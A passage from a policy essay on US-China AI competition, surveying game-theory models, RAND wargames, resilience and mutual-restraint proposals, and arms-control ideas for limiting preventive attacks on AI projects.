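| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States sabotages** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets 4 by sabotaging and 3 by cooperating. If China sabotages, the United States gets 2 by sabotaging and 1 by cooperating. Sabotage is therefore better for the United States in both cases, and the same is true for China.

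Root's last model adds shared risks that accumulate, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems and AI that does not do what its makers intend. These could make cooperation possible, particularly on keeping dangerous AI from spreading. In the example, suppose each act of sabotage lowers both countries' payoffs by 1.5 because it adds to these risks. Sabotaging a cooperative rival now yields 2.5 instead of 4, and mutual sabotage leaves each country with −1. Each country then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

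This result depends on both governments believing in the shared danger. If China believes in it and the United States does not, the United States will sabotage and China will hold back and end up with −0.5. In an earlier RAND model, governments also weigh the perceived benefits of being first against the perceived risks of going faster. Models like these can clarify a disagreement, but a government can't learn from them how large the benefits and risks actually are.

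### What exercises can add

RAND built a game called Breakwater to find out when competitors in AI might use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival. Among other things, RAND is studying players' beliefs about how quickly AI will develop. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) offers initial observations and hypotheses from early plays. These are a reason to run more games, but they do not yet provide an estimate of how often leaders would attack.

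In another exercise, Two Moonshots, players advise an American president. They learn from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential*, which covers six runs, players who believed the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response.

That fits the bargaining theory, but six groups are a small sample, and the participants don't face the real risk of losing a city. The scenario also gives them the Chinese decision and its deadline as intelligence, whereas much of the difficulty in 1957 or 1964 was working out whether such a report was true.

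### Preparing to ride out the danger

A government could instead make itself hard to hurt. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) borrow this idea from the Cold War in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. A nuclear force that can ride out an attack does not have to launch at the first warning, which makes a crisis less dangerous for both sides. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. Their strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it.

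In his essay for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller writes that companies and governments could protect an AI industry by defending data centres, hiding important facilities, guarding software and staff, and keeping spare capacity, perhaps in allied countries. He prefers measures that would make the United States less vulnerable without giving it new ways to attack China. SAC's alert did not fully meet that standard, since bombers ready to escape are also ready to attack.

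The costs of protection come early, and private companies would bear many of them. Companies may refuse to duplicate equipment or slow their work to guard against an attack they do not expect. Partial protection may also achieve little, since an attacker can target whatever remains exposed. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) responds to the objection about cost by treating resilience as part of the competition, because a country also has to keep its AI working when something goes wrong.

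Rideout conflicts with MAIM. If being able to sabotage American data centres reassures a rival, protecting those data centres makes it more afraid. The superpowers had the same problem with missile defences, which protected one country by weakening the other's deterrent. Mueller acknowledges that a state cannot maximise both the protection that deters an attack and the vulnerability that reassures a rival.

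The nuclear comparison is also imperfect, because a surviving data centre cannot be used to destroy a city in retaliation, as a surviving missile can. Rideout therefore works mainly by reducing what an attacker gains from sabotage, and leaves the threat of punishment to the armed forces. Like SAC's alert, such protection would be worth having even if the predicted danger never came. RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), an interview with both men, adds a reason to avoid winner-takes-all thinking. Frelinger says that everything in this competition depends on expectations about the future, which leaves a great deal of room for misunderstanding.

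### A promise not to attack

Mazarr proposes a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium, which combines resilience with reassurance. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also watch Chinese progress closely, keep investing enough not to fall far behind, and prepare its society for cyberattacks, engineered diseases and other harm from AI. Both countries could still build AI as fast as they liked, because the plan restricts only attacks.

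The plan rests on his forecast that superintelligence will come through many small steps, faster in some fields than in others, and that new ideas will take years to test and manufacture. If so, no single month would decide the contest, and each step would be small enough, in Powell's terms, for the two countries to adjust to. Mazarr is more worried about a series of separate disasters, such as a terrorist group using AI to design a lethal pathogen. Attacking another great power's data centres would do nothing to prevent these.

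The promise is the weakest part. Nobody could enforce it, and a government that changed its mind would have strong reasons to hide it. Mazarr accepts that promises alone would not be enough and treats them as a base for further steps. Governments would have to rely mainly on resilience and good intelligence.

His forecast could also be wrong. If AI systems began to do most AI research, progress might come in jumps, as Aschenbrenner expects. Mazarr grants that a single obvious threshold could change how both governments behave. Resilience would still help, but the promise would be harder to keep when it mattered most.

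### Could the two countries limit AI itself?

An agreement to slow down would need some way to check compliance. In their essay for Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI look almost the same, and both are spread through the economy. Inspectors would have to examine software, data and how armed forces use them, and what they learned could help their own country attack or compete. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off in the Cold War, but it is more severe for AI than for nuclear power, where inspectors can visit a power station without learning much about a country's tanks.

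Vaynman and Volpe propose the smaller goal of making military AI recognisable. Leading states and companies would form a cartel to set rules for doing this. Members might put digital marks in military systems, run them on separate hardware or keep them on isolated networks. Companies would join to keep access to government contracts and foreign markets. Vaynman and Volpe's model for the cartel is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on rules for civilian nuclear exports and restrict sales to outsiders.

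The history of rockets gives some support to the idea that governments can create such differences. In the 1960s, missiles and space launchers looked alike. By the 1970s the superpowers had put missiles in protected silos at remote sites, while space agencies kept large liquid-fuelled rockets above ground. This made each side's missiles easier to identify, though nobody had planned it as arms control.

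A cartel would not remove an AI window, because a country could follow the rules and still race ahead. Vaynman and Volpe also state that their scheme works only if being first to AGI does not bring an overwhelming advantage. Governments would therefore find a cartel easiest to agree on when they are least afraid of losing.

RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* examines a stricter bargain, in which both countries limit their progress. In its model, each government first decides how closely to supervise its own AI companies. Then, in each period until AGI arrives, both governments choose whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret. A government cannot prove to anyone else that its companies are holding back unless it can see what they are doing. Licences, inspections and registers of computing power are therefore useful for diplomacy as well as safety.

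In the model, fear of a shared catastrophe deters some cheating. The risk of detection has to deter the rest, but this deterrent weakens as AGI approaches. Suppose that a state gains 4 by cheating, and that a rival who catches it can impose a loss of 1 a month until AGI arrives. If the chance of getting caught is one in two, the expected loss with a year left is 6, so cheating is not worthwhile. With six months left, the expected loss is only 3, so cheating is worthwhile. RAND therefore suggests that states agree in advance on rewards and penalties that would still apply after AGI arrives. That agreement would have its own commitment problem, because a state that had reached AGI might be strong enough to ignore it.

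### How far does the nuclear comparison go?

The AI race resembles the Cold War more in its fears than in its weapons. In both rivalries, governments worry about a future they can't observe, and people who benefit from alarm have an audience.

| Question | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| What marks a decisive advance? | A test, or a force that can survive attack | No agreed threshold |
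| Who builds it? | Governments and their contractors | Mostly private companies |
| How fast can a rival follow? | Four years for the first Soviet bomb | Several months, for models since 2023 |
| What can outsiders count? | Silos, submarines and bombers | Some chips and data centres, but not abilities |
| What follows an attack? | Probably nuclear retaliation | Unclear, especially if the attack is secret |

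Some of these differences make a preventive attack less attractive. If a rival can follow within months, the leader has little time to exploit its advantage, and the follower has less reason to panic. Without an agreed threshold, no date stands out as the last chance to act. In 1964, by contrast, American officials could see a test tower and knew roughly what was about to happen.

Private control of AI makes mistakes more likely. Al Bayan's *خطأ خوارزمي قد يشعل حرباً* ("An algorithmic error may start a war"), a newspaper summary of an analysis in *The National Interest*, reports that private companies developed more than 90 per cent of the leading AI models in 2025, which makes national strength hard to measure. Private control also complicates deterrence, because a government could mistake a company's ambitious product for a national programme, or punish a state for something one of its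 companies did.

The analysis also describes an incident unrelated to who was ahead. On 26 September, an intelligence report prepared with the help of AI wrongly claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces got ready to intercept the ship before senior officials learned of the error. If the account is accurate, AI can create the kind of false alarm that governments would most need to avoid while watching each other's AI projects.

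### What restraint exists so far

The two governments have agreed on at least one limit. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The American AI commission had asked for such a commitment in 2021. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) calls the agreement modest in scope but a basis for further talks.

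The agreement shows that rivals can renounce a use of AI that both fear. It provides little evidence about whether either would give up an advantage, because neither had to stop developing anything and neither could inspect the other's command systems. The parties to the 1963 partial test ban could at least detect violations.

Some Chinese specialists want to go further. A commentary on the website of Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, accepts that no major power wants to fall behind, but argues that AI could cause cyberattacks, biological dangers and military accidents that spread across borders. It calls for AI safety to be on the agenda whenever Chinese and American leaders meet. The commentary is not government policy, but it suggests that people in Beijing can call for talks without denying that there is a contest.

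Beliefs about the window may determine whether such talks make progress. In Mazarr's reading, American officials are confident that they are ahead and can stay ahead, while Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Neither view gives a government much reason to attack. Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI would let it do to its rivals. He admits that Washington has much less influence over such claims than AI companies, which attract investors by promising that AGI will change everything.
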